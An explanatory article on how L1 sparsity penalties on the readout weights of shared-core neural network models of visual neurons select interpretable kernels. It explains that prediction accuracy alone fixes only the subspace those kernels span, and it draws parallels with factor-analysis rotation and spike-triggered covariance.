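# Sparse readout weights and the interpretability of learned features: why sparsity makes each unit's choice legible, and why the data alone fix only a subspace

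## What kind of model shares its features among many units?

Sparse readout weights make some neural networks easier to interpret. These networks describe an image with a shared set of learned features, then predict each of many outputs as its own weighted sum of those features. If training drives most of the weights in a sum to zero, the output depends on only one or a few features, and a person can read the remaining weights as a label for what the output computes. Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, proposed such a network for neurons in the visual system. They noted that in their simulation, other sets of features would have predicted the neurons just as well. The data alone didn't favor the readable set, which was selected by a penalty used in training.

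The proposal belongs to neural system identification, the branch of neuroscience that builds models of how a neuron responds to arbitrary stimuli. Because the models are themselves artificial neural networks, "neuron" could be ambiguous, so we call each output of a model a *unit*. A unit represents a recorded biological neuron in the neuroscience work, or a class such as "dog" in an image classifier.

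### One image, thousands of predictions

In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) showed six mice between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images each while using a microscope to record 29,608 neurons in primary visual cortex (V1, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes). Their network takes an image and predicts each neuron's response as a single number. For the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably, it captured 73% of the explainable variance (the variation in responses that is not noise) on images held back from training. A much simpler model with a single filtering stage captured 31%.

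Networks of this kind have two parts. The *core*, a stack of layers shared by all units, turns the image into features. Each unit also has its own *readout*, a set of linear weights that turns those features into its predicted response. *STSBench* (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides the parameters this way in models that predict the responses of 2,244 monkey neurons to short videos. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained one core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice.

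Most layers of the core are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of numbers, called a *kernel*, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each number by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. These sums, arranged by position, form a *feature map*.

D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies the kernel [1, −1] to an image 6 pixels high and 8 wide, white (1) at the sides with a black band (0) down the middle. At each position the kernel takes a pixel and subtracts its right-hand neighbour. Reading from left to right, the feature map contains 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the whole map becomes zero, because this kernel detects only vertical edges. The kernel can also be learned from the original image and its known output. In one run that started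 from random numbers, ten rounds of training produced roughly [1.04, −0.93].

All 42 positions in that map use the same two weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give this reuse of weights as one of the defining properties of convolution, and the rest of the design depends on it. A real layer applies many kernels to produce a stack of feature maps, which the next layer's kernels combine. With a nonlinear function between layers, a core can respond to patterns much more complicated than edges. Here, a *feature* is one map in the last shared stack.

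### Why neurons should share

The visual system extracts similar features at many places in the visual field. Klindt and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how this similarity can provide more data for fitting a model. Suppose ten neurons compute the same function of the image, each at a different position. An experimenter who knows the positions can shift each image to centre it on each neuron in turn, pool the recordings, and fit one model with ten times the data. Fitting ten separate regressions would not take advantage of the similarity.

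The positions of real neurons are unknown at the start, and their functions differ. But according to the 2017 paper, finding a neuron's position is much easier than learning its whole function from scratch, and neurons of the same type probably differ from each other far less than the types do.

Klindt and colleagues then measured the gain in simulation. Every simulated neuron applied the same 17 × 17 pixel filter at its own location in a noise image. The filter responds to a spot that contrasts with its surround. Regression fitted to one neuron at a time explained around 60% of the explainable variance with 4,000 samples. A convolutional network fitted to ten neurons jointly matched that with less than a quarter of the samples. The gains tailed off between 100 and 1,000 neurons, apparently because estimating the filter was no longer the main difficulty. A model given the true filter, which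 had to learn only the locations, barely improved on the 1,000-neuron fit.

The evidence from real neurons is more mixed. Wang and colleagues froze their shared core and fitted only the remaining parts of the model to new mice. These models needed less than 30 minutes of recording to pass a given level of accuracy in all of the mice, while models trained from scratch on each mouse needed more than 60. Du and colleagues found almost no benefit in fitting many neurons together. Models of single neurons did very slightly worse, and the gap vanished when they used first-layer kernels from a model of the whole population, which is itself a kind of sharing. The likely reason for the difference is the amount of data, since Du and colleagues had some 30,000 images per neuron, which left little to learn from other neurons.

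Besides saving data, sharing features makes the readout weights comparable across neurons, which is necessary for using them as labels. If each neuron had its own set of kernels, a weight of 0.8 on "feature 3" would mean something different for every neuron.

### The factorised readout

A readout with a free weight for every feature at every position can be very large relative to the available data. Klindt and colleagues placed some of their simulated neurons on a 32 × 32 grid, and 48 features worked best on their mouse recordings. With those dimensions, the readout would need 32 × 32 × 48 = 49,152 weights per neuron, but the mouse recordings included at most 1,800 training images.

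Their solution was to split each neuron's weights into a *spatial mask*, which specifies where in the image the neuron looks, and a list of *feature weights*, which specifies how much of each feature it uses. The predicted response of neuron $n$ is

$$\hat r_n = \sum_{i,j,k} c_{ijk}\, m_{ijn}\, w_{kn}$$

where $c_{ijk}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $m_{ijn}$ is the neuron's mask at that position, and $w_{kn}$ is its weight on feature $k$. If the mask is 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, and the only nonzero feature weight is a 1 on a vertical-edge feature, then the prediction is simply the value of the vertical-edge map at that spot. The count falls to 1,024 mask weights plus 48 feature weights, or 1,072 per neuron, about one forty-sixth of the original number.

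The factorised readout uses fewer weights, but it requires the neuron to use the same mixture of features everywhere inside its mask. The full set of 49,152 weights can describe a neuron that responds to a vertical edge on the left together with a horizontal edge on the right. The factorised readout can't, unless the core already contains a feature for that combination. Klindt and colleagues count this restriction as an advantage because it forces the computation into the core, where all neurons share it, and leaves only selection to the readout.

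Training minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b,n}\left(y_{bn}-\hat r_{bn}\right)^2 + \lambda_m \sum_{i,j,n}\left|m_{ijn}\right| + \lambda_w \sum_{k,n}\left|w_{kn}\right|$$

The first term is the squared gap between the recorded response $y_{bn}$ and the prediction, summed over neurons and averaged over a batch of $B$ images. The other two terms penalize the absolute size of the mask weights and the feature weights, with strengths $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_w$ respectively. The network rescales every feature map to a fixed variance before the readout. Without this step, doubling a feature map and halving the weights on it would reduce the penalty without changing the prediction.

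On the mouse recordings (three scans of 103, 55 and 102 neurons), the factorised model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the measured responses, compared with 0.43 for the same kind of network with an unfactorised readout and 0.47 for an earlier network without convolutions. Factorising the readout therefore improved prediction on these small datasets, apart from any effect on interpretation. Trepka and colleagues still use a factorised readout for video, though many later models replace the mask with a single learned position.

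### What the penalty does to a weight

The penalty on absolute values is called an *L1 penalty*. The common alternative, an *L2 penalty*, penalizes the sum of squared weights. The L1 penalty pulls a weight toward zero with the same force however small the weight gets, so it can make the weight exactly zero. The pull of the L2 penalty weakens in proportion to the weight, so it shrinks the weight without bringing it all the way to zero.

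*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the rule for L1 with strength $\lambda$ in the simplest setting, where the features are uncorrelated and of equal scale. Every weight moves towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any weight smaller than that in magnitude becomes exactly zero. L2 multiplies every weight by $1/(1+\lambda)$. Suppose the best-fitting weights without a penalty are 2.0, 0.6 and −0.3, and set $\lambda = 1$.

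| Penalty | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| L1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| L2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.15 |

A list of weights is *sparse* if most of its entries are zero, and *one-hot* if exactly one is nonzero. In a model with 48 features, a one-hot neuron has 47 zero weights, and its label is the name of the feature with the nonzero weight.

*Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) plots two weights as the axes of a graph and treats the penalty as a limit on their size. An L1 limit confines the weights to a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and an L2 limit confines them to a disk. The best solution within the limit is the point where the error contours, which are ellipses around the unpenalised solution, first touch the permitted region. With a diamond, that point is often a corner, where one of the weights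 is zero, whereas a disk has no corners. An L1 penalty therefore makes sparse weights likely but doesn't guarantee them. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows a case in which the ellipse touches the diamond partway along an edge, so both weights are nonzero.

### Spans, bases and a barcode

Explaining the problem that Klindt and colleagues noticed requires two terms from linear algebra, *span* and *basis*. A kernel with two numbers, like the edge detector [1, −1], can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper that goes one step right and one step down. With a second arrow, [1, 1], we can reach every point on the sheet by stretching, shrinking, reversing and adding the two. The *span* of a set of kernels is everything we can reach this way, and a *basis* is a smallest set that reaches all of it. The pair [1, 0] and [0, 1] is also a basis for the sheet, as is any other pair of arrows that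 don't lie along one line. The sheet therefore has infinitely many bases, and nothing about it makes one of them the correct choice.

Larger kernels work the same way. A 17 × 17 kernel is a vector with 289 coordinates, and two such kernels span a plane. Convolution is linear, so adding two kernels adds their feature maps, and a readout that can weight the maps freely can produce the map of any kernel in that plane.

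Neuroscientists use this vocabulary for the whole core. Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, describe the core as a set of basis functions spanning the space of the neurons' input-output functions. "Basis" is slightly loose here, because they also think the core probably contains more features than it needs, in which case several different lists of weights can describe nearly the same neuron.

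Neuroscientists want to use the weights to sort neurons into functional types, which are groups of neurons that perform the same computation at different places. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, note that such types are well established in the retina, but that it remains unclear whether they exist in mouse visual cortex. A factorised readout looks like the right tool for finding them, because two neurons of one type should share feature weights but have different masks. Klindt and colleagues therefore suggested treating the feature weights as a "barcode" for the cell type. Later authors tend to call these weights the neuron's *embedding*.

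The barcode idea depends on sparse weights being legible, and a simulation in the 2017 paper is encouraging. The simulation had two cell types, and each neuron ended up using one of two kernels, so its feature weights more or less identified its type. The same paragraph of the paper also claims that any other kernels spanning the same subspace would have predicted equally well. The two claims are compatible, but a barcode is written in terms of a particular set of kernels, and predictive accuracy can't determine which set to use.

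In a recent study of larger models, *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks on the same recordings from freely moving mice, changing only the part that processes the image. Two of the networks predicted the neurons about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But a linear classifier trained on each network's internal features to distinguish eight orientations of a grating was right 78% of the time with one network and 61% with the other. This result is similar to the point about kernels, but the comparison is loose because the two networks had different architectures and only roughly equal scores, while the point about kernels concerns a single architecture and predictions that match exactly.

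## Why does a good fit leave the kernels undetermined?

For a single architecture, the tie between different sets of kernels is exact, and it follows from one line of matrix algebra. In the linear simulation by Klindt and colleagues, the network has one convolutional layer and no nonlinear function. Write each of its $K$ kernels as a column of numbers and place the columns side by side in a matrix $V$. Two kernels of 17 × 17 pixels, for example, give a matrix with 289 rows and 2 columns. The feature weights go into a second matrix, $W$, which has one column $w_n$ for each neuron. If $x_{ij}$ is the patch of image under the kernel at position $(i,j)$, the predicted response of neuron $n$ is

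$$\hat r_n = \sum_{i,j} m_{ijn}\; x_{ij}^{\top} V w_n$$

where $m_{ijn}$ is the spatial mask, as before. The kernels and feature weights enter this formula only through the product $V w_n$, which is itself a filter the size of one kernel. This is the neuron's *effective filter*, its own blend of the shared kernels, and the columns of $VW$ are the effective filters of all the neurons.

Now take any $K \times K$ matrix $M$ that has an inverse, meaning a matrix $M^{-1}$ that undoes it. Then

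$$VW = (VM)(M^{-1}W)$$

The columns of $VM$ are new kernels, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and $M^{-1}W$ contains new feature weights that compensate for the change. The masks and every neuron's effective filter stay the same, so the network makes the same prediction for every possible image. We call this operation *mixing*.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Two-pixel kernels are enough to show the effect. Neuron A uses only $v_1 = [1, -1]$, the edge detector from the textbook example, and neuron B uses only $v_2 = [1, 1]$, which measures brightness by adding the two pixels. We can replace these kernels with their sum, $v_1 + v_2 = [2, 0]$, and their difference, $v_1 - v_2 = [0, -2]$, each of which depends on a single pixel. The table shows both versions applied to a patch with pixel values 3 and 1.

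| | Edge and brightness kernels | Single-pixel kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | [1, −1] and [1, 1] | [2, 0] and [0, −2] |
| Feature values for the patch (3, 1) | 2 and 4 | 6 and −2 |
| Weights of neuron A | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Weights of neuron B | 0, 1 | ½, −½ |
| Prediction for neuron A | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction for neuron B | 4 | 4 |

The weights in the middle column suggest that A is an edge neuron and B is a brightness neuron. Those on the right suggest that both neurons use both features equally and differ only in the sign of one weight. Both accounts correctly describe the same two functions.

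No score computed from the predictions can distinguish the two versions. Squared error, correlation and likelihood are the same for both on training images, held-out images and kinds of image the animal has never seen. A longer recording doesn't help. Adding a neuron doesn't help either if its effective filter lies in the same span, because either pair of kernels can produce that filter.

The result isn't limited to convolutional models of neurons. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove a general version for linear readouts fitted by maximum likelihood, whether the output is a class or a number. Suppose that an invertible matrix turns one core's features into another's, and that each core has a single best readout. The two fitted models then make identical predictions for every input, because the readout weights absorb the inverse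 of the matrix. (The same paper cites proofs that training fixes many deep networks up to just such a matrix.)

When data are scarce, held-out accuracy can carry some information about the kernels, but only because the penalty used in training makes one version easier to fit. Lachapelle and colleagues fitted penalised regressions to simulated data in which only 5% of the features mattered. With very few samples, an L1 penalty gave better predictions from the original features than from mixed ones, and the difference disappeared as the number of samples grew.

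### What the data do fix

In the example with 289-pixel kernels, $V$ contains 578 numbers. Specifying a plane in 289-dimensional space takes 574 of them, and the other four, the entries of $M$, specify two vectors within that plane. In general $M$ has $K^2$ free numbers, so it would have 2,304 in a linear network with 48 features.

With enough data, the recordings determine the plane, or in general the subspace, and each neuron's effective filter within it, and hence the predictions. This requires that the neurons' filters together span the subspace. If all the recorded neurons were copies of neuron A, the data would fix only the line through [1, −1], and the second kernel could be anything.

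Strictly, the data determine the filter over the whole image, which combines kernel and mask, but not the filter's exact position within the kernel. Klindt and colleagues point out that shifting a kernel by one pixel and the mask by one pixel in the opposite direction gives, in principle, the same output. A badly placed mask can push part of the filter off the edge of the kernel, so they started each mask at a rough estimate of the neuron's location.

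Their simulation of two cell types, with 500 neurons of each, was also less tidy than the two-pixel example because the true filters varied within a type. Two kernels can't reproduce a thousand different filters, so at best they span the plane that comes closest to all of them. Training with the L1 penalty produced kernels that resembled the average filter of each type.

A parameter is *identifiable* if two models with different values of it can never produce the same data. Neural networks usually don't meet this standard, so *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2021) defines weaker ones for models of hidden variables. Two models are *linearly equivalent* if an invertible matrix (plus a constant shift) converts one set of features into the other. They are *permutation-equivalent* if the conversion only reorders, rescales and shifts individual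 features. A good fit with a linear readout gives at most linear equivalence, but a barcode for cell types requires permutation equivalence.

### Why normalisation and L2 penalties aren't enough

Klindt and colleagues normalise every feature map to a fixed variance, which removes $K$ of the $K^2$ free numbers. If the images are white noise with unit variance at each pixel, a feature's variance is the sum of the squared entries of its kernel. Normalising therefore turns the edge and brightness kernels into [0.71, −0.71] and [0.71, 0.71], and the single-pixel kernels into [1, 0] and [0, −1]. All four have the same length, but each can still point in any direction in the plane, so two numbers remain free in each pair, one angle per kernel.

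An L2 penalty narrows the choice further. If two kernels are almost parallel, some neurons need large weights of opposite sign to build their filters, and the squares of those weights add a large penalty. But the two versions in the example have the same L2 penalty. Suppose neuron A's effective filter is [0.71, −0.71]. Its weights are (1, 0) on the normalised edge and brightness kernels, while on the single-pixel kernels both weights have absolute value 0.71. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, but the sum of absolute values is 1 in the first and 1.41 in the second, so an L1 penalty can break the tie.

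The L2 tie arises because a sum of squared weights is the squared length of the weight vector, which rotation doesn't change. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotating them leaves their variances unchanged too. So normalisation and an L2 penalty together don't determine a unique rotation of these features. A rotation in $K$ dimensions has $K(K-1)/2$ free parameters, which is 1 for two features and 1,128 for 48.

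Some networks undo the normalisation before the readout. In *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex*, Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018) extended the 2017 design to 6,005 neurons in mouse V1, with a core that computes 16 features at eight orientations each. After every normalisation, the network applies a learned scale and constant to each feature map, so even the scale of a feature is free.

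Ecker and colleagues also report that the 2017 model kept its feature weights positive. This constraint excludes the single-pixel kernels in the table, because neuron B needs a weight of −½, but it still allows other kernels. If we keep [1, 1] and replace [1, −1] with [0.5, −1.5], neuron A needs positive weights of 1 and ½, and the predictions do not change.

### What a nonlinearity changes

The algebra so far assumes that the features pass unchanged from the kernels to the readout. Many networks apply a nonlinear function in between, most commonly the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones as they are.

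On the patch (3, 1), a ReLU leaves the edge and brightness features at 2 and 4, so the predictions for A and B stay the same. It changes the single-pixel features from 6 and −2 to 6 and 0, and the weights from the table then give a prediction of 3 for both neurons.

Choosing new weights wouldn't fix this. A feature followed by a ReLU is zero on one side of a boundary and rises on the other, so its graph has a crease along the boundary. The edge kernel's crease lies where the patch's two pixels are equal, while each single-pixel kernel's crease lies where its pixel is zero. A weighted sum of the single-pixel features can't have a crease where neither feature has one.

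With a ReLU, we can still reorder the features, or multiply a kernel by a positive number and divide the weights on its feature by the same number, without changing the model's output. Reversing a kernel's sign generally does change the output, because the ReLU then keeps the part of the feature that it previously set to zero. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) notes that reordering is common to many architectures, while positive rescaling is more specific to ReLU and other functions for which doubling the input doubles the output. For their mouse recordings, Klindt and colleagues used a smooth relative of the ReLU, $\log(1+e^x)$, which lacks that property. Rescaling a kernel therefore changes the feature's shape, and dividing the readout weights can't compensate.

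In *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, Ramakrishnan (2026) studies how completely a network's function determines its parameters when the network has one layer of ReLU features and a linear readout. Any setting of the parameters can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that the function determines everything except the order of the features and the positive scale of each. Ramakrishnan also classifies the exceptions. A feature that no unit uses can have any kernel. If a kernel is zero, its feature is a constant, which the readout's own constant can replace. If one feature's kernel and constant are the same positive multiple of another's, a unit can divide its weight between the two features in any proportion.

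The remaining exceptions come from the identity $\text{relu}(z) - \text{relu}(-z) = z$. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which two networks with three features each compute the same function of two inputs:

$$\text{relu}(x_1+x_2-2)+\text{relu}(-x_1-1)+\text{relu}(-x_2-1)-6$$

$$\text{relu}(-x_1-x_2+2)+\text{relu}(x_1+1)+\text{relu}(x_2+1)-10$$

At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, the first gives 2 + 0 + 0 − 6 = −4 and the second gives 0 + 4 + 2 − 10 = −4. The second reverses the signs of all three features. By the identity, each reversal leaves a linear term, and the three terms add up to −4 for every input, which the change in the final constant absorbs. The three features have different boundaries, so this example contradicts a common summary of the subject. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) states that networks of this kind have no freedom beyond order and positive scale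 unless two features share a boundary.

Sign reversals of this kind should be rare when many neurons share the features, because the leftover terms have to cancel for each neuron separately, and they can't cancel for a neuron that uses only one of the reversed features. Duplicated features are a bigger concern in practice, because the cores of these models probably contain more features than necessary. If features 3 and 7 are copies, one neuron can use feature 3 and another of the same type can use feature 7. Their barcodes then have nothing in common, although the neurons compute the same thing.

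In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) count the independent ways in which a deeper network's function can vary with its parameters. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden features. At that maximum, a ReLU layer with 48 features leaves 48 numbers undetermined, one scale per feature, where a linear layer leaves 2,304. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks in which removing any feature would change the function, but the parameters can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing it. So removing surplus features doesn't guarantee that the rest are identifiable.

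These theorems support the general picture, but they don't show that it holds for the neuroscience models. Grillo and Montúfar consider layers in which every weight is free. In a convolutional layer, most of the corresponding weights are zero or repeated, so convolutional networks could all be exceptions. The theorems also concern functions that agree exactly on every input, whereas a noisy recording can't distinguish two networks that agree only closely.

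### Which models leave the mixing free

Klindt and colleagues' remark about other kernels in the same subspace is exactly right for the linear simulation they were discussing, but it doesn't carry over to the nonlinear simulation in the same paper. In the nonlinear simulation, the model had to predict 1,000 artificial neurons from four feature maps of VGG-19, a network for recognising objects in photographs. The fitted model had three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 4 features, each followed by a ReLU. The remark doesn't carry over because general mixing can't pass through the ReLU after the last layer.

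Ecker and colleagues put a nonlinear function after the first and second convolutional layers but not after the third, which feeds the readout. As a result, they note in a footnote, reversing the sign of all the filters that generate a feature, along with every neuron's weight on it, leaves the predictions unchanged. The same reasoning covers other mixings of the features, as long as they treat the eight orientations alike. For example, the same 16 × 16 matrix can be applied at every orientation, which leaves 256 numbers free. The nonlinear function at the end of the readout doesn't prevent this, because it acts on the weighted sum, which mixing doesn't change. Apart from the penalties used in training, nothing in this model favours the 16 learned features over mixtures of them.

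### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists encountered this freedom long before anyone trained a convolutional network. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many test scores by a few hidden factors, such as verbal ability. Each test has a *loading* on each factor, which plays the part of a readout weight. If the factors are uncorrelated with unit variance and the loadings form a matrix $\Lambda$, the correlation between two different tests is the corresponding entry of $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$. For any rotation $R$,

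$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^{\top} = \Lambda R R^{\top} \Lambda^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$$

so rotated factors explain the correlations equally well.

Suppose two vocabulary tests have loadings of (0.8, 0) on two factors, and two shape puzzles have loadings of (0, 0.8). An analyst would call the factors verbal and spatial ability. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees can give loadings of (0.57, 0.57) for the vocabulary tests and (0.57, −0.57) for the puzzles. Now every test depends on the first factor, which looks like general ability, while the second looks like a leaning towards words over shapes. Both sets of loadings imply a correlation of 0.64 within each pair of tests and 0 between the pairs.

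The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in the 1930s and 1940s that analysts should rotate the factors until they reach *simple structure*, in which each test has loadings near zero on as many factors as possible. A sparse readout applies much the same preference during training, when the features themselves can still change, whereas Thurstone's analysts rotated the factors after the fit was complete. In both cases the preference is an assumption about the subject matter, namely that each test or neuron involves only a few of the underlying factors.

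### Filters recovered only as a subspace

Neuroscientists ran into the problem again when they tried to find several filters in a single neuron. In a standard experiment, they show random noise and collect the stimuli that came just before the neuron fired a spike, or electrical pulse. The average of these stimuli can estimate the filter if the neuron has only one. But as Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) explain in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, when the neuron has several filters, the average lies in their span and needn't match any one of them.

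*Spike-triggered covariance* uses the variances of the stimuli that precede spikes, as well as their average. When the noise is Gaussian, these stimuli vary as much as the rest of the noise along any direction that doesn't affect the neuron, but their variance usually differs along a direction that does. The directions with unusual variance span the subspace that contains the filters.

In *Spike-triggered covariance*, Samengo and Gollisch (2012) applied the method to a simulated neuron with two known filters and 5,000 spikes. It found two directions that spanned the same plane as the filters but didn't match them individually. They say the method can recover only the plane. It assumes that the chance of a spike is some unknown function of all the filter outputs together, so for any mixing of the filters, the function can be adjusted to keep the chance of a spike the same. A ReLU layer lacks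 this flexibility because its nonlinearity has a fixed form and acts on each feature separately.

Their simulated neuron also shows that applying a nonlinearity to each filter separately doesn't always prevent mixing. The chance of a spike depended only on the sum of the two squared filter outputs. If the outputs are 3 and 1, that sum is 10. Rotating the filters by 45 degrees changes the outputs to 2.83 and 1.41, whose squares, 8 and 2, also add up to 10. Every rotation preserves an equally weighted sum of squares, so the data can't distinguish the rotated filters from the originals. The standard model of complex cells, a class of neurons in visual cortex, uses the same kind of sum.

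Researchers often present the recovered subspace as a set of perpendicular filters. According to *Identifying functional bases for multidimensional neural computations* (2013), this makes the neuron's computation hard to infer because the stimulus features involved often overlap.

In *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017) used recordings from salamander ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, to compare two ways of choosing filters for the same cells. A ganglion cell pools signals from several bipolar cells, each covering a small patch of the image. Spike-triggered covariance gave patterns resembling the waves of a Fourier decomposition, spread across the region to which the ganglion cell responds. The second method described the same stimuli as weighted sums of 20 patterns in which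 no pixel could be negative. Some of these patterns looked like noise, but others were compact patches that together covered the region.

Nobody can check whether the two sets of patterns are bases for the same subspace, because the covariance method couldn't clearly separate relevant directions from irrelevant ones. The ban on negative pixels also doesn't determine the patches by itself. It excludes the difference of two separate patches but not their sum, and the weights in this method can take either sign to compensate. The rest of the fitting procedure must therefore help make the patches compact.

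Liu and colleagues also recorded directly from 17 bipolar cells, which gave them independent evidence that the patches were meaningful. For nine of these cells, the region the cell responded to overlapped by more than half with a patch inferred from a ganglion cell, and the best overlap was 0.86. The other eight had no matching patch, which Liu and colleagues expected in some cases because a bipolar cell doesn't connect to every nearby ganglion cell.

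## How does a sparsity penalty choose among equally good kernels?

Klindt and colleagues simulated 1,000 linear neurons, 500 of each of two types, and trained a model to predict them using two shared kernels and an L1 penalty on the readout weights. Each neuron's readout selected one kernel, which more or less identified the neuron's type, and each kernel resembled the average filter of one type. But any other kernels "spanning the same subspace" would have predicted the neurons equally well.

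The averaging happens because 500 slightly different neurons have to share one kernel. If the kernel has the same weight for all of them, the squared error is smallest when the kernel times that weight equals the mean of their filters. This is close to k-means clustering, which assigns each item to the nearest of a few centres and then moves each centre to the average of its items. In *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) mention clustering as a special case of sparse dictionary learning.

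If a neuron differs a little from its type's average, giving the other kernel some weight would usually improve the prediction slightly. Suppose the neuron's best weights without a penalty are 0.95 and 0.08. If the two features are uncorrelated, an L1 penalty of strength 0.2 shrinks each weight by 0.1, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.85 and 0. The penalty removes a small but real difference between this neuron and others of its type. That is fine for sorting neurons into types, but the sparse label carries less information than the original weights.

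### The error is tied, but the total isn't

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute readout weights. Mixing the kernels leaves the error unchanged but generally changes this sum, so among kernels that predict equally well, training favours those with the smallest sum.

We can work out the difference for the simplest case. Suppose the two types have perpendicular filters $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1, with no variation within a type, and the images are white noise. Now rotate both kernels by an angle $t$ within their plane:

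$$u_1 = \cos t\; v_1 + \sin t\; v_2, \qquad u_2 = -\sin t\; v_1 + \cos t\; v_2$$

For the predictions to stay the same, a neuron of the first type needs weights of $\cos t$ and $-\sin t$ on the new kernels, and a neuron of the second type needs $\sin t$ and $\cos t$. For either type, the L1 penalty is $|\cos t| + |\sin t|$, while the L2 penalty is $\cos^2 t + \sin^2 t$, which is always 1.

| Rotation | Weights of a type 1 neuron | L1 cost | L2 cost |
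|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5° | 1.00, −0.09 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.94, −0.34 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71, −0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 90° | 0, −1 | 1 | 1 |

The kernels in all five rows give the same predictions for the same 1,000 neurons. The total L1 penalty rises from 1,000 when the kernels match the types to 1,414 at 45 degrees. It returns to 1,000 at 90 degrees because the kernels have then swapped places, one with its sign reversed. The penalty is higher at every angle in between, since the square of each neuron's L1 penalty is $1 + |\sin 2t|$ at angle $t$.

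The penalty also has a sharp corner at zero. Rotating the kernels one degree out of alignment raises it by about 1.7%, and the increase is nearly proportional to the angle. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) explain that smooth criteria in factor analysis, which lack this corner, hardly distinguish a loading of zero from a tiny one, so they tend to produce many small loadings where the true ones are exactly zero.

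The L2 column is constant because rotation doesn't change a sum of squared weights. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, used this fact to prove that rotating the input features doesn't change the predictions of L2-penalized logistic regression, a method for predicting a yes-or-no label. With an L1 penalty, rotation can change the predictions. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) draws the same contrast for learned encodings, and notes that an L1 penalty still allows the features to change order.

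### How strong does the penalty have to be?

When kernels fit the data exactly equally well, a sparsity penalty of any positive strength can in principle choose among them. Liu, Wallin and colleagues prove a version of this for factor analysis. Under some regularity conditions, as the penalty's strength approaches zero, the penalised solution approaches the best-fitting solution with the smallest sum of absolute loadings. In that limit, the penalty chooses among the best-fitting solutions without reducing accuracy.

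A penalty of ordinary strength also worsens the fit. With a strength of 0.1, a neuron that matches one kernel gets a weight of 0.95 instead of 1, which leaves 0.25% of its variance unexplained. If we rotate the kernels by 45 degrees, hold them fixed and refit the weights under the same penalty, both weights shrink by 0.05 and the unexplained variance doubles to 0.5%. The two sets of kernels therefore fit equally well only if we convert the weights so that the neuron's predicted response stays the same, or if the penalty is negligible.

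This small difference is enough to train a core. In the main method of Lachapelle and colleagues, the penalty applies only when fitting the readouts, and the core learns from prediction error alone. The core can still reduce this error by unmixing its features, because penalised readouts lose less accuracy on unmixed features. Moving the penalty into the core's objective gave very similar results.

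They tested the method on computer-generated images of simple 3D shapes, where the factors that vary from image to image are known. Each task was to predict a weighted sum of a few of these factors, plus noise. Except when the penalty was very strong, the L1 and L2 versions both learned features equivalent to the true factors up to an invertible matrix, so both had found the right subspace. At well-chosen penalty strengths, the L1 version's features matched individual factors at least as well as the L2 version's in every setting. The L1 version also matched or beat a third method, which looked for mixtures of the L2 features that were statistically independent of each other. Strong correlations between the true factors made the third method much worse, but the L1 version still performed well.

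### Why the one-hot solution is the cheapest

The rotation example assumed two perpendicular filters, but neither assumption is necessary. Suppose there are several types, all neurons of a type share a filter, and every feature has a variance of 1 over the images. Scale each neuron's response to a variance of 1 as well, and take a neuron whose response is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k f_k$ of the features $f_k$. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, which is a form of the triangle inequality. Therefore

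$$1 = \mathrm{sd}\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k\Big) \le \sum_k |w_k|\,\mathrm{sd}(f_k) = \sum_k |w_k|$$

The right-hand side is the neuron's L1 cost, so no neuron can cost less than 1, whatever the kernels are.

A neuron's penalty is exactly 1 only if all the terms in its sum vary in exact proportion, which makes them all multiples of one feature. The neuron's response then equals that feature, up to sign. If the images are varied enough to tell different filters apart, the neuron's filter must also be one of the kernels, up to sign.

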